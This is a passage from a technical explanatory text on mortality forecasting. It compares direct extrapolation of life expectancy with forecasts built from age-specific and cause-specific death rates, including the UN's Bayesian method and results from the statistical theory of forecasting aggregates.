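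For countries where life expectancy is already high, the long-run forecast depends mostly on z. Raftery and colleagues kept z from falling below zero, so life expectancy never stops rising on average, and capped it at 1.15 years per five-year period, just above the 1.11 that Oeppen and Vaupel had estimated for record male life expectancy. Their estimates of z averaged 0.84, twice the value in the UN's medium curve, and over 50 years that difference adds up to 4.4 years. For Japanese men, the model projected a rise from 79 years to 95.2 by the end of the century, with an 80% interval from 90.3 to 99.2. Japan's official projection, from a modified Lee–Carter model, levelled off earlier.

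### How the United Nations uses the model

The UN adopted the Bayesian approach for its official projections in 2015. A practical reason for starting from life expectancy is that many countries lack good death rates by age, which Lee–Carter needs for at least three points in time. When Raftery and colleagues wrote, only 89 of the 230 countries and areas that the UN covered had death registration good enough to measure those rates directly.

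The UN Population Division's latest projections, *World Population Prospects 2024*, apply the model to women's life expectancy in one-year steps. The UN estimated the curves from the gains between 1950 and 2023, leaving out 2020 and 2021 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. It then simulated 10,000 future paths for each country and used their mean as the standard projection.

Men's life expectancy comes from a second model, for the gap between the sexes, which Raftery, Lalic and Gerland developed in *Joint probabilistic projection of female and male life expectancy*. Pascariu and colleagues based their version on it. In the UN's projections, the gap tends to narrow once women's life expectancy reaches about 75, and from 86 onward it stays constant apart from random shocks. A further step, separate from the forecast, converts life expectancy into death rates by age for the population projections.

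The UN assumes much slower gains in the distant future than the record line implies. It set the cap on z so that women's life expectancy in leading countries eventually rises by about 1.25 years per decade. This is roughly how fast the age of the oldest woman to die each year has risen since around 1970 in countries such as Sweden and Norway. The UN Population Division reasons that the average length of life cannot rise faster than the maximum forever. That is true, but the average could in principle gain on the maximum for a long time before it had to slow down.

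Over 50 years, a gain of 0.125 years per year adds 6.3 years to women's life expectancy. The double-gap model's line adds 10.5 years, and Oeppen and Vaupel's slope would add 12.2. Although all three forecasts are direct, they differ so much at long horizons that testing one provides little evidence about the accuracy of the others. In particular, testing the random walk with drift does not test the UN's method, in which the drift shrinks as life expectancy rises.

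### What life expectancy alone leaves out

Two populations with the same life expectancy can have different death rates. One may have higher mortality in middle age and the other among the very old, but a direct forecast of life expectancy doesn't distinguish between them. *Mortality Forecasting as a Flow Field in Tucker Decomposition Space* (2026) makes this its main criticism of the UN's method. According to the paper, the method reduces all the death rates for both sexes to a single number and must then rebuild them from average patterns, which loses whatever was distinctive about the country.

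The same loss of age detail makes it hard to account for particular causes of death. Raftery and colleagues excluded countries with generalised HIV/AIDS epidemics from their study because AIDS kills mainly young and middle-aged adults and disrupts the usual relation between the level of life expectancy and its gains. Smoking, whose effects vary by birth cohort, causes a milder version of the same problem.

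Trends at each age are easier to see in the death rates, but Torri replies that forecasting them separately does not guarantee a sensible path for life expectancy and has frequently led to forecasts that were too low.

However, direct forecasts can also be inconsistent with each other when a planner needs more than one. A pension fund, for example, needs both life expectancy at birth and remaining life expectancy at 65. The direct route forecasts each from its own history, even though life expectancy at birth cannot exceed 65 plus the remaining life expectancy at 65. It would equal that limit only if nobody died before 65. In 2014, life expectancy at birth was 2.9 years below the limit for French women and 2.4 years below it for Swedish women.

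The double-gap forecasts for 2050 put life expectancy at birth above its upper limit, which is 65 plus the remaining life expectancy at 65. For French women they give 92.82 years at birth and 27.79 further years at 65, so the limit is 92.79. For Swedish women the forecast at birth is 90.41 and the limit is 90.37. The excess is only a few hundredths of a year, but no set of death rates could produce either pair of figures. The inconsistency comes from extending two separate lines, one for life expectancy at birth, which rises by 0.21 years a year, and one for life expectancy at 65, which rises by 0.127. A forecaster who uses the indirect route can avoid this by calculating both figures from the same life table.

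## Why the same history gives different long-run trends

If the log death rate at every age follows a straight line over time, life expectancy generally does not. Two forecasters who use the same history can therefore predict life expectancies that differ by years if one extends a straight line through life expectancy and the other extends straight lines through the log death rates.

A straight line in the log of a death rate means that the rate falls by the same percentage each year. The effect on life expectancy depends on the ages at which people die. In a hypothetical population with the same death rate m at every age, e0 is 1/m, so a rate of 0.02 gives 50 years. If the rate falls by 1% a year, e0 rises by 1% a year, and the yearly gain grows from half a year at first to more than 0.8 of a year after five decades.

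Now suppose 10% of children die soon after birth and everyone else lives to 80, so e0 is 72. If the child death rate falls by 3% a year, e0 rises by 3.6 years in the first 20 years but by only 2.0 in the next 20. The gains shrink because e0 can never pass 80. Actual life tables combine the two effects, and either can dominate.

### What makes up a year's gain

Vaupel and Canudas Romo (2003), in *Decomposing Change in Life Expectancy*, give a formula that separates these effects. Suppose the death rate at age a falls by a proportion ρ(a) in a year. That proportion of the deaths at age a no longer happens, and each person saved lives e(a) more years on average, where e(a) is the remaining life expectancy at that age. If f(a) is the share of life-table deaths that occur at age a, then

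yearly gain in e0 = sum over all ages of ρ(a) × f(a) × e(a)

Since the f(a) add up to 1, this is the average of ρ × e across deaths. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so

yearly gain in e0 = ρ̄ × e† + Cov(ρ, e)

The first factor, ρ̄, is the average rate of mortality improvement, with most weight on the ages at which most people die. The second, e† ("e-dagger"), is the average number of years that people lose by dying when they do. Someone who dies at 60, when other 60-year-olds can expect 22 more years, loses 22. The covariance is positive if death rates fall faster than average at the ages where people who die lose the most years, usually the younger ones. It is zero if death rates fall at the same rate at all ages.

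The table shows the results for Sweden.

| | 1903 | 1953 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | 53.4 | 71.9 | 79.3 |
| Average improvement, ρ̄ | 1.85% | 2.08% | 1.59% |
| Average years lost at death, e† | 22.4 | 12.0 | 10.1 |
| ρ̄ × e† | 0.414 | 0.249 | 0.159 |
| Covariance | 0.044 | 0.042 | 0.032 |
| Yearly gain in life expectancy | 0.458 | 0.291 | 0.191 |

Death rates were falling slightly faster in 1953 than in 1903, yet life expectancy was rising much more slowly because the years lost per death had almost halved. In 1903, 55% of the yearly gain came from lower death rates among children under three, who had decades to live if they survived, while in 1998 half of it came from lower death rates among people aged 60 to 79. For life expectancy to rise as fast in 1998 as in 1903, with the same covariance, death rates would have had to fall by an average of 4.2% a year.

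If death rates fall by the same percentage at every age, the covariance disappears and the formula reduces to an older result by the demographer Nathan Keyfitz. The percentage rise in e0 is then the percentage fall in death rates multiplied by e†/e0, a ratio known as the entropy of the life table. By this formula, a 1% fall in all death rates would have raised Swedish life expectancy by 0.42% in 1903 and by 0.13% in 1998.

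In the formula, extending log death rates along straight lines means holding every ρ(a) fixed while f(a) and e(a) change as people live longer. Extending e0 along a straight line means holding the whole sum fixed, which requires death rates to fall faster and faster when e† is falling.

A direct forecast of life expectancy therefore depends on which historical period it extrapolates. According to Wilmoth (2005), in *Overview and Discussion of the Social Security Mortality Projections*, life expectancy in the United States rose from 47.7 years in 1900 to 76.6 in 2000, and 72% of the rise came before 1950. The rise slowed partly because few child deaths were left to prevent. A straight line fitted to the whole century projects some of the gains from saving children into the future, when they can no longer be repeated.

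### When the two routes agree

There is one important case in which steady percentage falls in death rates do produce a steady rise in life expectancy. Adult death rates rise roughly exponentially with age, a pattern that the actuary Benjamin Gompertz described in 1825:

death rate at age x = A × exp(bx)

Here A is the death rate at age 0 and b is the slope of the log death rate with age (a different quantity from the Lee–Carter sensitivities). With b = 0.1, the death rate doubles about every seven years of age.

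Let the rates at all ages fall by r a year. After t years the death rate at age x is

A × exp(bx − rt) = A × exp(b(x − (r/b)t))

This is the original curve moved to the right by (r/b)t years of age. If r is 1% and b is 0.1, the curve moves by one year of age per decade. After a decade, a 71-year-old faces the risk that a 70-year-old used to face, and the typical age at death is one year higher.

This is exact for the most common age at death, M. Missov, Lenart and colleagues rewrite the curve in *The Gompertz force of mortality in terms of the modal age*, using M in place of A, so that the death rate at age x is b × exp(b(x − M)). A fall of r at every age then raises M by r/b without changing the curve's shape. Life expectancy rises slightly less because the curve is cut off at age 0. Its exact yearly gain is (r/b)(1 − A × e0). With b = 0.1 and M = 85, the correction is about 0.2% of the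 gain, too small to matter in a forecast.

The assumption about b is realistic. Under a Gompertz curve, 1/b should nearly equal the average years lost by people who die after 30. Vaupel and Canudas Romo estimated 1/b from Swedish death rates between ages 30 and 95 and compared it with that average. The two values were 13.8 and 12.4 years in 1900, 10.5 and 10.0 in 1950, and 10.1 and 10.0 in 2000. *The modal age at death and the shifting mortality hypothesis* studies the same kind of shift in low-mortality countries. In its models, the most common age at death keeps rising while the spread of deaths around it approaches a constant.

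Once deaths in childhood and early adulthood are rare, extending log death rates and extending life expectancy can therefore give the same forecast, provided that death rates fall at the same pace at all the important ages. The formula also provides a quick check on any straight-line forecast. With b = 0.1, the record line's slope of 0.243 years per year would require death rates to fall by about 2.4% a year at all the ages where people commonly die. Wilmoth estimates that American death rates above age 65 fell by 0.91% a year between 1950 and 2000.

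### When old-age death rates fall more slowly

Most of the disagreement between the routes comes from uneven improvement. An invented example with three blocks of ages is enough to reproduce it. Let q1 be the probability of dying before 30, q2 the probability that a 30-year-old dies before 60, and m3 the death rate at every age from 60. If deaths in the first two blocks occur halfway through on average, life expectancy is

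e0 = 30(1 − q1/2) + 30(1 − q1)(1 − q2/2) + (1 − q1)(1 − q2)/m3

Each term is the number of years lived in one block. At the start, q1 is 0.05, q2 is 0.15 and m3 is 0.05, so the terms are 29.25, 26.36 and 16.15, which add up to 71.8 years. q1, q2 and m3 then fall continuously at 3%, 2% and 0.5% a year, as they would in a Lee–Carter forecast with a steadily falling index and low sensitivity at old ages.

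| Years from the start | q1 | q2 | m3 | e0 | Line through the first two values of e0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 71.8 | 71.8 |
| 20 | 0.027 | 0.101 | 0.045 | 76.6 | 76.6 |
| 40 | 0.015 | 0.067 | 0.041 | 80.8 | 81.5 |
| 60 | 0.008 | 0.045 | 0.037 | 84.5 | 86.4 |

A direct forecast made at year 20, using only the first two values of e0, gives 86.4 years for year 60. An indirect forecast that extends the three log series gives 84.5. The gap between the forecasts is 0.7 years at a horizon of 20 years and 1.9 years at a horizon of 40, so it more than doubles when the horizon doubles.

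At the start, the three blocks contribute about equally to an annual gain of 0.27 years. By year 60 the gain has fallen to 0.18, and 0.13 of that comes from people over 60, whose death rate falls most slowly. So few people die young by then that further progress at young ages adds little. In the decomposition, ρ̄ has dropped from 0.84% to 0.59% a year, although no block's own rate of improvement has changed. The covariance has also shrunk, from 0.07 to 0.02.

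After roughly 75 years, the gains in this example begin to grow again. This is an artifact of using a single death rate, m3, for all ages above 60. Remaining life expectancy at 60 is then 1/m3, which rises by a constant percentage each year. If the death rate instead rose with age along a Gompertz curve, and death rates at all old ages fell by 0.5% a year, the gain would settle near r/b.

The forecast of 84.5 is right here only because the example fixes the rates of improvement in advance. If the death rate above 60 fell by 0.68% a year from year 20 instead of 0.5%, with the younger blocks on the same course, life expectancy would reach 86.4 and the direct forecast would be right. The gap of almost two years between the forecasts therefore corresponds to a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points a year in how fast the death rate above 60 falls.

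History gives some support to the higher figure. In the United States, Wilmoth found that the decline in mortality above age 65 sped up from 0.56% a year in 1900–1950 to 0.91% in 1950–2000. Meanwhile it slowed from 3.56% to 2.90% among children under 15, and from 1.52% to 1.22% between ages 15 and 64. Progress thus shifted towards the ages that had come to matter most for life expectancy, as it did in Australia. But such an acceleration may not happen again, and American progress at the highest ages stalled after 1980.

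Jarner (2014), in *Stochastic frailty models for modeling and forecasting mortality*, offers a reason why improvement at old ages might speed up even if medical progress is steady. Some people are frailer than others, and face a higher risk of death throughout life. The frail tend to die early, so those who reach 90 are unusually robust. When everyone's risk falls, more frail people survive to 90, so the death rate at that age falls less than it otherwise would.

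If frailty has a gamma distribution, the average frailty of survivors is 1 / (1 + σ²I), where σ² is the variance of frailty at birth and I is the total risk that a person of average frailty has accumulated by that age. Suppose σ² = 0.25 and 10% of a generation reach 90. The survivors' average frailty is then 0.56. If a later generation faces half the risk at every age, 27% reach 90 and their average frailty is 0.72, so the death rate at 90 falls by only 36%. If risks halve again, it falls by a further 42%. The same medical progress lowers the death rate more the second time because the average frailty of survivors rises less.

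If this explanation is right, a forecaster who holds old-age improvement at its historical average will predict too little improvement. This mechanism alone can speed up improvement in the observed death rate until it approaches the underlying rate of progress, but not beyond that rate. The explanation is plausible but hard to confirm because nobody can observe frailty directly.

### Five straight lines through one history

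As well as death rates and life expectancy, a forecaster can extend any other measure in the life table along a straight line, on any scale. If the chance of dying between two ages was 0.5 twenty years ago and is 0.4 now, straight lines fitted to those two observations using four choices of measure and scale give four different forecasts.

| Straight line in | Chance of dying in 20 years | In 40 years |
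|---|---|---|
| The log of the chance of dying | 0.320 | 0.256 |
| The log odds of dying | 0.308 | 0.229 |
| The chance of dying itself | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| The log of the chance of surviving | 0.280 | 0.136 |

All four fit the data perfectly. Extending the last line by another 20 years would put the chance of surviving above 1, so a line can fit the past well and still give an impossible forecast.

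Bergeron-Boucher and colleagues made this comparison with real life tables, for women and men in 18 countries. They fitted linear models to five measures over 1960–2014. For the four measures that vary by age, they used the same procedure each time, a Lee–Carter type of model whose time index follows a regression line. Only the measure and its transformation changed, with these effects:

- Death rates, as logs: the rate of improvement at each age stays constant, and the gains in life expectancy shrink.
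- Probabilities of dying, as log odds: improvement speeds up as the probability q falls, but only towards a limit. It equals the limit multiplied by 1 − q, so at an age where q is 0.01 it has already reached 99% of the limit. The forecasts are therefore almost the same as those from death rates.
- Survivors to each age, as the log odds of having died by then: growth in survival slows towards zero, since nobody can have more than a 100% chance of surviving. The death rates behind it nevertheless fall faster and faster.
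- Life-table deaths at each age, as the log of their ratio to the geometric mean across ages: the death rates again fall faster over time, and this transformation sets no upper limit on how fast the deaths at an age can change.
- Life expectancy, untransformed: it rises by the same amount each year.

The table adds up the projected gains for 2015–2025 and 2025–2035 in five of the 36 populations, in years of life expectancy.

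| | Death rates | Probabilities of dying | Survivors | Deaths by age | Life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, women | 3.97 | 4.10 | 7.35 | 6.48 | 6.02 |
| Portugal, women | 3.07 | 3.11 | 4.41 | 4.16 | 6.46 |
| France, women | 3.18 | 3.24 | 4.54 | 4.65 | 4.50 |
| United States, women | 2.32 | 2.33 | 2.82 | 2.99 | 3.02 |
| Denmark, men | 2.25 | 2.26 | 2.55 | 2.62 | 2.84 |

In every country and for both sexes, forecasts based on death rates and probabilities of dying gave smaller gains in life expectancy than forecasts based on the other three measures. Their gains also shrank from one decade to the next. For Japanese women, the death-rate model projects a gain of 2.09 years in the first decade and 1.88 in the second.

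Four of the five models forecast life expectancy indirectly, and their forecasts differ from one another about as much as they differ from the direct forecast. For French women, the forecasts from survivors and from deaths by age are within 0.15 years of the direct forecast, while the forecast from death rates is 1.3 years below it. For Japanese women, the forecasts from survivors and from deaths by age are both above the direct forecast. Pessimism is more specific to models that extrapolate log death rates linearly, and to closely related models, than to indirect forecasts in general, to which forecasters often attribute it.

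The gap between the highest and lowest of the five forecasts for 2040 ranged from 0.8 years for Danish men to 6.1 years for Portuguese women. Differences in the forecast yearly gains explain almost all of the Danish gap, but only a little over four years of the Portuguese one. The rest probably comes from differences in the starting level, because each model starts from its own regression line instead of the last observed value, and Portuguese life expectancy did not rise in a straight line after 1960.

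Bergeron-Boucher and colleagues could not fully separate the effect of the measure from that of the transformation, because most transformations suit only one kind of measure. But they showed that the measure matters by itself. If a Gompertz curve of death rates falls by a constant percentage a year, the percentage growth in the number of survivors to a given age slows towards zero. Log death rates and log survivors therefore cannot both follow straight lines over time, even though the transformation is the same.

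The authors expect the ranking of the forecasts to hold wherever mortality is falling, and the differences between them to grow with the horizon. They limit this claim to simple linear models, since a model that lets the rates of improvement change could remove much of the difference. The ranking also doesn't show which measure to trust, and in their backtests the most accurate one varied with sex and period.

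### Breaking death rates down by cause

The same arithmetic applies when a forecaster splits each death rate into causes. According to *Modelling cause of death mortality and the impact of cause elimination*, the demographer John Wilmoth showed in 1995 that Lee–Carter forecasts of total mortality were consistently lower, and so more optimistic, than the sum of separate forecasts for each cause.

Suppose two causes each account for half the deaths at some age, and the death rate from one is falling by 3% a year and from the other by 1%. The total death rate is then falling by 2% a year. Extending that pace for 50 years brings the total down to 37% of its present level. Extending each cause separately brings it down only to 41%, because the slower-falling cause makes up a growing share of deaths. By year 50 that share is 73%, and the total is falling by only 1.5% a year. After a century, the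 forecast by cause is 54% higher than the forecast from the total alone.

In general, the total falls at the average of the separate rates of decline, weighted by each cause's current share of deaths. The slowest cause gains share every year, pulling the average towards its own rate. The average falls at a speed equal to the variance of the rates of decline, weighted by the same shares. In the example the variance is 0.01 squared, or 0.0001, so the total's rate of decline drops by about 0.01 percentage points a year at first. The total's decline slows unless all causes fall at the same rate.

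In Japan in the 1980s, trends in death rates differed widely between causes. Vaupel and Canudas Romo applied a version of their decomposition to each cause and found that death rates from cerebrovascular disease, mainly stroke, were falling by 7.0% a year, fast enough to halve in a decade. This decline accounted for 0.129 years of the 0.288-year annual gain in life expectancy. Average death rates from cancer were rising by 0.1% a year and those from infectious diseases by 0.7%. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of life-table deaths due to cerebrovascular disease fell from 24.3% to 16.1%, and the share due to cancer rose from 18.5% to 21.6%.

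Extending those trends in straight lines would soon exhaust the gains from falling stroke mortality, with nothing to replace them. If mortality from even one cause keeps rising, total mortality must eventually rise too, however fast the other causes decline. A forecast of all-cause mortality avoids this result by implicitly assuming that new sources of progress will replace old ones as they run out.

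The official projections for the American pension system included such a slowdown. For the 2003 projections, the system's trustees set 70 long-run rates of mortality decline, one for each combination of five age groups, two sexes and seven groups of causes of death. Wilmoth, who served on an expert panel that reviewed them, explains that these rates stayed fixed for the last 50 years of the 75-year projection. Yet total mortality at each age fell more and more slowly, solely because the mix of causes changed.

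The panel thought it was reasonable to assume a gradual slowdown over such a long period, but objected that the method hid this assumption inside 70 separate numbers, some with little visible basis. For cancer at ages 65 to 84, the trustees assumed the death rate would fall by 0.5% a year, although between 1979 and 1999 it had risen slightly for men and by more than 1% a year for women. The panel recommended projecting all causes together and stating any slowdown openly.

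Forecasters can also produce figures by cause without making the total depend on the mix of causes. Oeppen's *Coherent forecasting of multiple-decrement life tables* forecasts life-table deaths by age and cause together, so a death prevented from one cause must be counted at another age or under another cause. *A Dirichlet-Multinomial-Poisson framework* (Nigri, Shang and Ungolo, 2026) models the total death rate at each age along with each cause's share, then multiplies the two to get the forecast for each cause. A cause whose death rate falls slowly can then account for a growing share of deaths without slowing the fall in the total.

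Information about causes is most useful when it helps forecasters anticipate a change in trend. Smoking is again the main example, and *Trends in causes of death in low-mortality countries* (2014) concludes that allowing for it can improve projections. A straight line fitted to lung cancer deaths while they were rising would have projected them to rise indefinitely.

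## How forecast errors add up, cancel and grow with the horizon

Direct and indirect forecasts can differ even without random error, because linear trends in log death rates do not produce a linear trend in life expectancy. Real death rates also undergo random shocks, and forecasters estimate their models from only a few decades of data. The resulting errors can leave either forecast more accurate or, as in the first case below, neither.

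### When both routes make the same error

Suppose the aggregate a is a sum of N components y with fixed weights w:

a(t) = w₁y₁(t) + w₂y₂(t) + … + w_N y_N(t)

The forecaster applies a random walk with drift to every series, and estimates each drift from the first and last observations, which are T years apart. The following derivation is original to this text, though it needs only simple algebra. If n is the last year of data, the forecast for component i after h more years is

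yᵢ(n) + h × (yᵢ(n) − yᵢ(n−T)) / T

The indirect route multiplies each forecast by its weight and adds them up. The weighted last values add up to a(n) and the weighted first values to a(n−T), so the result is

a(n) + h × (a(n) − a(n−T)) / T

When the weights are fixed and each series is extended at its average yearly change, the weighted sum of the component forecasts equals the direct forecast. Suppose two components have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and over 20 years the first rises from 10 to 20 while the second falls from 30 to 25. The aggregate rises from 18 to 22, or 0.2 a year, so the direct forecast for 50 years ahead is 32. The component forecasts are 45 and 12.5, and their weighted sum is also 32, so both methods will have the same error whatever the aggregate turns out to be.

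Clements and Hendry (2010), in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, note a similar equality for an even simpler method, which forecasts that each series will stay at its last value.

If direct or indirect forecasts are more accurate, the advantage must therefore come from a non-linear formula, different models or different information. A formula with changing weights is non-linear because it multiplies two quantities that both vary. Lütkepohl (2010), in *Forecasting Nonlinear Aggregates and Aggregates with Time-varying Weights*, gives the example of the European Union's unemployment rate, which weights each country's rate by its share of the workforce. *Hierarchical forecasting* (2026) gives an example with different models, in which each series follows the time-series model that suits it best and the component forecasts no longer add up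 to the forecast of the total.

### What component data can add

In Lütkepohl's framework, the aggregate can be any function of the components, and the forecaster does not need to know the function. He compares a forecast that uses only the aggregate's own past with one from a joint model of the aggregate and some or all of the components, in which each series can depend on the past of every other. For life expectancy, a joint model might contain e0 and the death rates at several ages.

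If the forecaster knows the true models and their coefficients, the joint forecast never has a larger mean squared error than the direct one, at any horizon, because the forecaster can always ignore the extra information. The two forecasts are equally accurate at every horizon only if the components' past does not help to predict the aggregate once the aggregate's own past is known.

How long the joint model's advantage lasts depends on the kind of series. A stationary series fluctuates around a fixed level, and both forecasts approach that level as the horizon grows, so the advantage eventually vanishes. In a series with a stochastic trend, such as a random walk, shocks have permanent effects, and the advantage can last at any horizon. Life expectancy belongs to the second case because it has no fixed level to return to.

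A small example illustrates the size of the advantage. Suppose an aggregate is the sum of a random walk, whose yearly shocks have a variance of 1, and a second component that takes a fresh random value each year, also with a variance of 1. If the aggregate jumps, a forecaster who sees both components knows whether the jump is permanent. A forecaster who sees only the aggregate has to estimate the permanent part from the aggregate's history, and even the best estimate has an error variance of 0.62.

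| Horizon (years) | Mean squared error with component data | Mean squared error from the aggregate alone | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.62 | 31% |
| 10 | 11 | 11.62 | 5.6% |
| 50 | 51 | 51.62 | 1.2% |

The advantage never disappears, but after 50 years it is tiny compared with the error from future shocks that neither forecaster could have predicted. So even under ideal conditions, knowing today's components can help a lot at short horizons but hardly at all at long ones.

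### A joint forecast is not a sum of separate forecasts

Lütkepohl's comparison leaves out a common form of the indirect route, in which the forecaster predicts each component from its own past and adds up the results. This method requires knowing the formula and having data on every component, which his framework does not assume. His result therefore does not prove that the indirect route is better in theory.

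Adding separate forecasts can predict a total less accurately than forecasting it directly, even when every model is correct. Suppose energy prices receive a new shock with a variance of 1 each year, and transport prices repeat the previous year's energy shock exactly. Each series on its own is pure noise, so the best separate forecast of each is its average, and the sum of the two forecasts has a mean squared error of 2. But the total is correlated with its own previous value, so a direct forecast that adds half of last year's deviation from the average has an error of only 1.5. A joint model has an error of 1 because it uses last year's energy shock to predict transport prices. Two years ahead, all three methods have an error of 2.

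*Forecasting Contemporaneous Aggregates with Stochastic Aggregation Weights* (Brüggemann and Lütkepohl, 2011) treats the direct forecast, the joint forecast and the sum of separate forecasts as different methods. The Lee–Carter model is a further variant that uses a single index for all ages. If that restriction is wrong, Lütkepohl's theorem does not guarantee that the model's forecast of life expectancy will be more accurate than a direct one.

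### The cost of estimating more

The theorem also assumes that the forecaster knows the coefficients. In practice the forecaster has to estimate them from data, and a joint model has many more of them than a model of the aggregate. If each of n components depends on last year's value of all n, the joint model has n(n + 1) coefficients, including the constants. Clements and Hendry compare this with the two coefficients in a simple model of the aggregate. With death rates at 100 ages, the joint model needs 10,100 coefficients, but 50 years of data contain only 5,000 death rates. Forecasters therefore have to simplify, either by restricting how death rates at different ages move together, as Lee and Carter did, or by ignoring the links between ages.

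Lütkepohl ran simulations to see when the benefit of component data outweighs this drawback. He generated five independent components and combined them with weights that varied slightly over time. Each component carried over a fixed fraction of its previous value. He then compared a direct forecast with joint models containing one to five of the components, using 5,000 simulated samples for each design. The table gives the results for samples of 100 observations.

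| Fraction carried over by the five components | One period ahead | Six periods ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for all five | Component data made forecasts worse, and more so with each component added | Also worse, but by slightly less |
| 0.95, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 | With one lag, component data helped, and two components were best | One component was best |
| 0.9, −0.9, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 | Component data helped, even in the largest model | Little gain, except in models with very few lags |

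When all the components behave alike, their separate histories add almost no information to the aggregate's history, so estimating the extra coefficients adds error and does little to improve the forecast. The losses in accuracy were much smaller with 250 observations. In the second design, a model with four lags of each series did worse than the direct forecast once it included more than one component. These simulations used stationary series and short horizons, so they illustrate the trade-off but do not show which method is better for a 50-year forecast of life expectancy.

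When data are scarce, it can be better to ignore the links between components. Brüggemann and Lütkepohl forecast the combined GDP growth of the United States, Canada and Mexico, with as few as 40 quarters of data for the earliest forecasts. Four quarters ahead, over 1995–2007 and with one common rule for choosing the number of lags, adding up separate forecasts gave an RMSE 7.5% below that of the direct forecast, and a joint model containing the aggregate gave one 4.5% below. When they extended the test to 2010, which included the financial crisis, the advantage shrank to 1.7% for the separate forecasts and 2.7% for the joint model. These differences are small and their order depends on the test period, so they do not establish a general ranking.

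### Hendry and Hubrich's third option

Hendry and Hubrich (2006), in *Forecasting Economic Aggregates by Disaggregates*, point out that a forecaster can use component data without forecasting the components. They put past values of the components into the model of the aggregate:

a(t+1) = c + κa(t) + β₁y₁(t) + β₂y₂(t) + … + error

A direct forecast of life expectancy might predict next year's e0 from this year's e0 and this year's death rates at ages 0, 50 and 80. In theory, forecasting each component and combining the results gives the same answer if both methods use the same information, including the components, and the forecaster knows the true relationships. The direct method avoids forecasting the weights needed to combine the components.

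The method becomes harder to use at long horizons. The equation above forecasts only one year ahead, so a forecast for two years ahead needs next year's components. The forecaster must either model the components after all or fit a separate equation for each horizon. An equation for 50 years ahead needs pairs of observations 50 years apart, and a century of data contains only about 50 such pairs, nearly all of them overlapping.

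Hendry and Hubrich also analyse the separate effects of changes in the weights, in the correlations between components, in the coefficients of the components, and in the aggregate's dependence on its own past. The first three kinds of change favour a model that contains only the aggregate. A forecaster who uses components can reduce the risk from these changes by including only a few important components, or by summarising many in one or two common factors.

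Their later article, *Combining Disaggregate Forecasts or Combining Disaggregate Information to Forecast an Aggregate* (Hendry and Hubrich, 2011), shows that if the coefficients shift right at the end of the data, all the methods become less accurate, but their relative accuracy does not change. Differences in accuracy between the methods come from misspecified models and estimation error. Adding component information to the aggregate's model improved forecasts of the aggregate, both in simulations and for American inflation.

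Clements and Hendry show that the result about timing no longer holds if the shift comes one period earlier, so that it has already affected the last observation. The forecasts then react differently to the shift. Suppose one component keeps 90% of its distance from its normal level each year and another keeps 30%. With equal shocks to both, a simple model of their sum keeps about 80%. If the second component's normal level now rises by 1, the component itself will have risen by 0.7 by the last observation and by 0.91 a year later.

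The component model treats the rise of 0.7 as temporary and forecasts that only 0.21 will remain, so its error is 0.70. The direct forecast carries over 0.56, so its error is 0.35. If the normal level of the first component rises by 1 instead, the errors are 0.10 for the indirect forecast and 0.11 for the direct one. A model of the aggregate can therefore forecast better after a shift because it is wrong about the component that shifted, but a forecaster can't know in advance where a shift will occur.

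For trending series, changes in the drift harm forecasts most. If the summary quantity is a fixed weighted sum and the drift is estimated in the simple way used earlier, a change in drift after the forecast is made adds the same error to the direct and indirect forecasts.

### Do errors in the components cancel?

A common argument for the indirect route is that errors in the components partly cancel when the forecaster adds them up. How far they cancel depends on their correlation. Suppose the forecasts of two components have errors with variance s² and correlation r. The variance of the summed error is

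s² + s² + 2rs² = 2s²(1 + r)

When two forecast errors have the same typical size, s, and a correlation of r, they cancel completely if r is −1. If r is 0, the typical error of their sum is 1.41s. If r is 1, nothing cancels and the typical error of the sum is 2s.

Correlation between errors makes a larger difference when there are many components. If N components each have error variance s² and their errors are independent, their equally weighted average has error variance s²/N. *Nowcasting and aggregation* (2025) obtains the same rate of decline for more general weights, as long as no component dominates. If every pair of errors has correlation r, the variance of the average is s²(r + (1 − r)/N), which never falls below rs² however many components there are.

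Errors in different components are likely to become more correlated as the horizon grows, because lasting changes tend to affect many components. Suppose 100 components share a random walk whose yearly shocks have a variance of 1. Each component also has its own independent error, with a variance of 9 at every horizon.

| Horizon (years) | Correlation between errors | Typical error of one component | Typical error of the average |
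|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 0.85 | 7.7 | 7.1 |

Averaging removes about two thirds of the typical error one year ahead, but only 8% fifty years ahead. Death rates probably behave somewhat like this, because a bad influenza season or a misrecorded age affects particular ages for a short time, while a change in the pace of medical progress affects many ages for decades. In the Lee–Carter model, errors from the single index are perfectly correlated across ages, so they do not cancel at any horizon.

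When shocks to different components offset each other, direct forecasts benefit as well as indirect ones, because the shocks have also offset each other in the history of the aggregate. With fixed weights and simple drifts, both benefit equally. Cancellation is therefore a weaker argument for the indirect route than it may seem, even at short horizons. The indirect route gains only if its component models are better in some other way, and it can lose if their forecasts all have the same error. Hendry and Hubrich cite earlier work by Hubrich on euro-area inflation, in which unexpected shocks pushed several components in the same direction and adding up their forecasts gave poor results a year ahead.

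### Plug-in bias

A non-linear formula creates another error, even without estimation error. Suppose the log of a death rate is equally likely to rise or fall by 0.5. The average change in the log is zero, so converting the average log back to a rate gives the present rate. But the two possible rates are 1.65 and 0.61 times the present rate, and their average is 1.13 times the present rate. Plug-in bias is this difference between the formula applied to the average input and the average of the formula's results.

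For a series whose logarithm has a normal distribution with mean μ and variance v, the average is exp(μ + v/2). Converting the mean log gives only exp(μ), so the correct average is larger by a factor of exp(v/2). For a random walk with a yearly standard deviation of 0.05, v is h × 0.05², so the factor is

exp(h × 0.05² / 2) = exp(0.00125h)

The last column of the table also includes the error from estimating the drift on 50 years of data, calculated with the variance formula for the random walk with drift.

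| Horizon (years) | Plug-in forecast too low by a factor of | With error in the drift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.001 | 1.001 |
| 10 | 1.013 | 1.015 |
| 25 | 1.032 | 1.048 |
| 50 | 1.064 | 1.133 |

*Forecasting Levels of log Variables in Vector Autoregressions* (Bårdsen and Lütkepohl, 2010) derives the factor for models with several series. The factor has an upper limit and is usually small if the log series is stationary, but it can grow without limit if the series has a stochastic trend.

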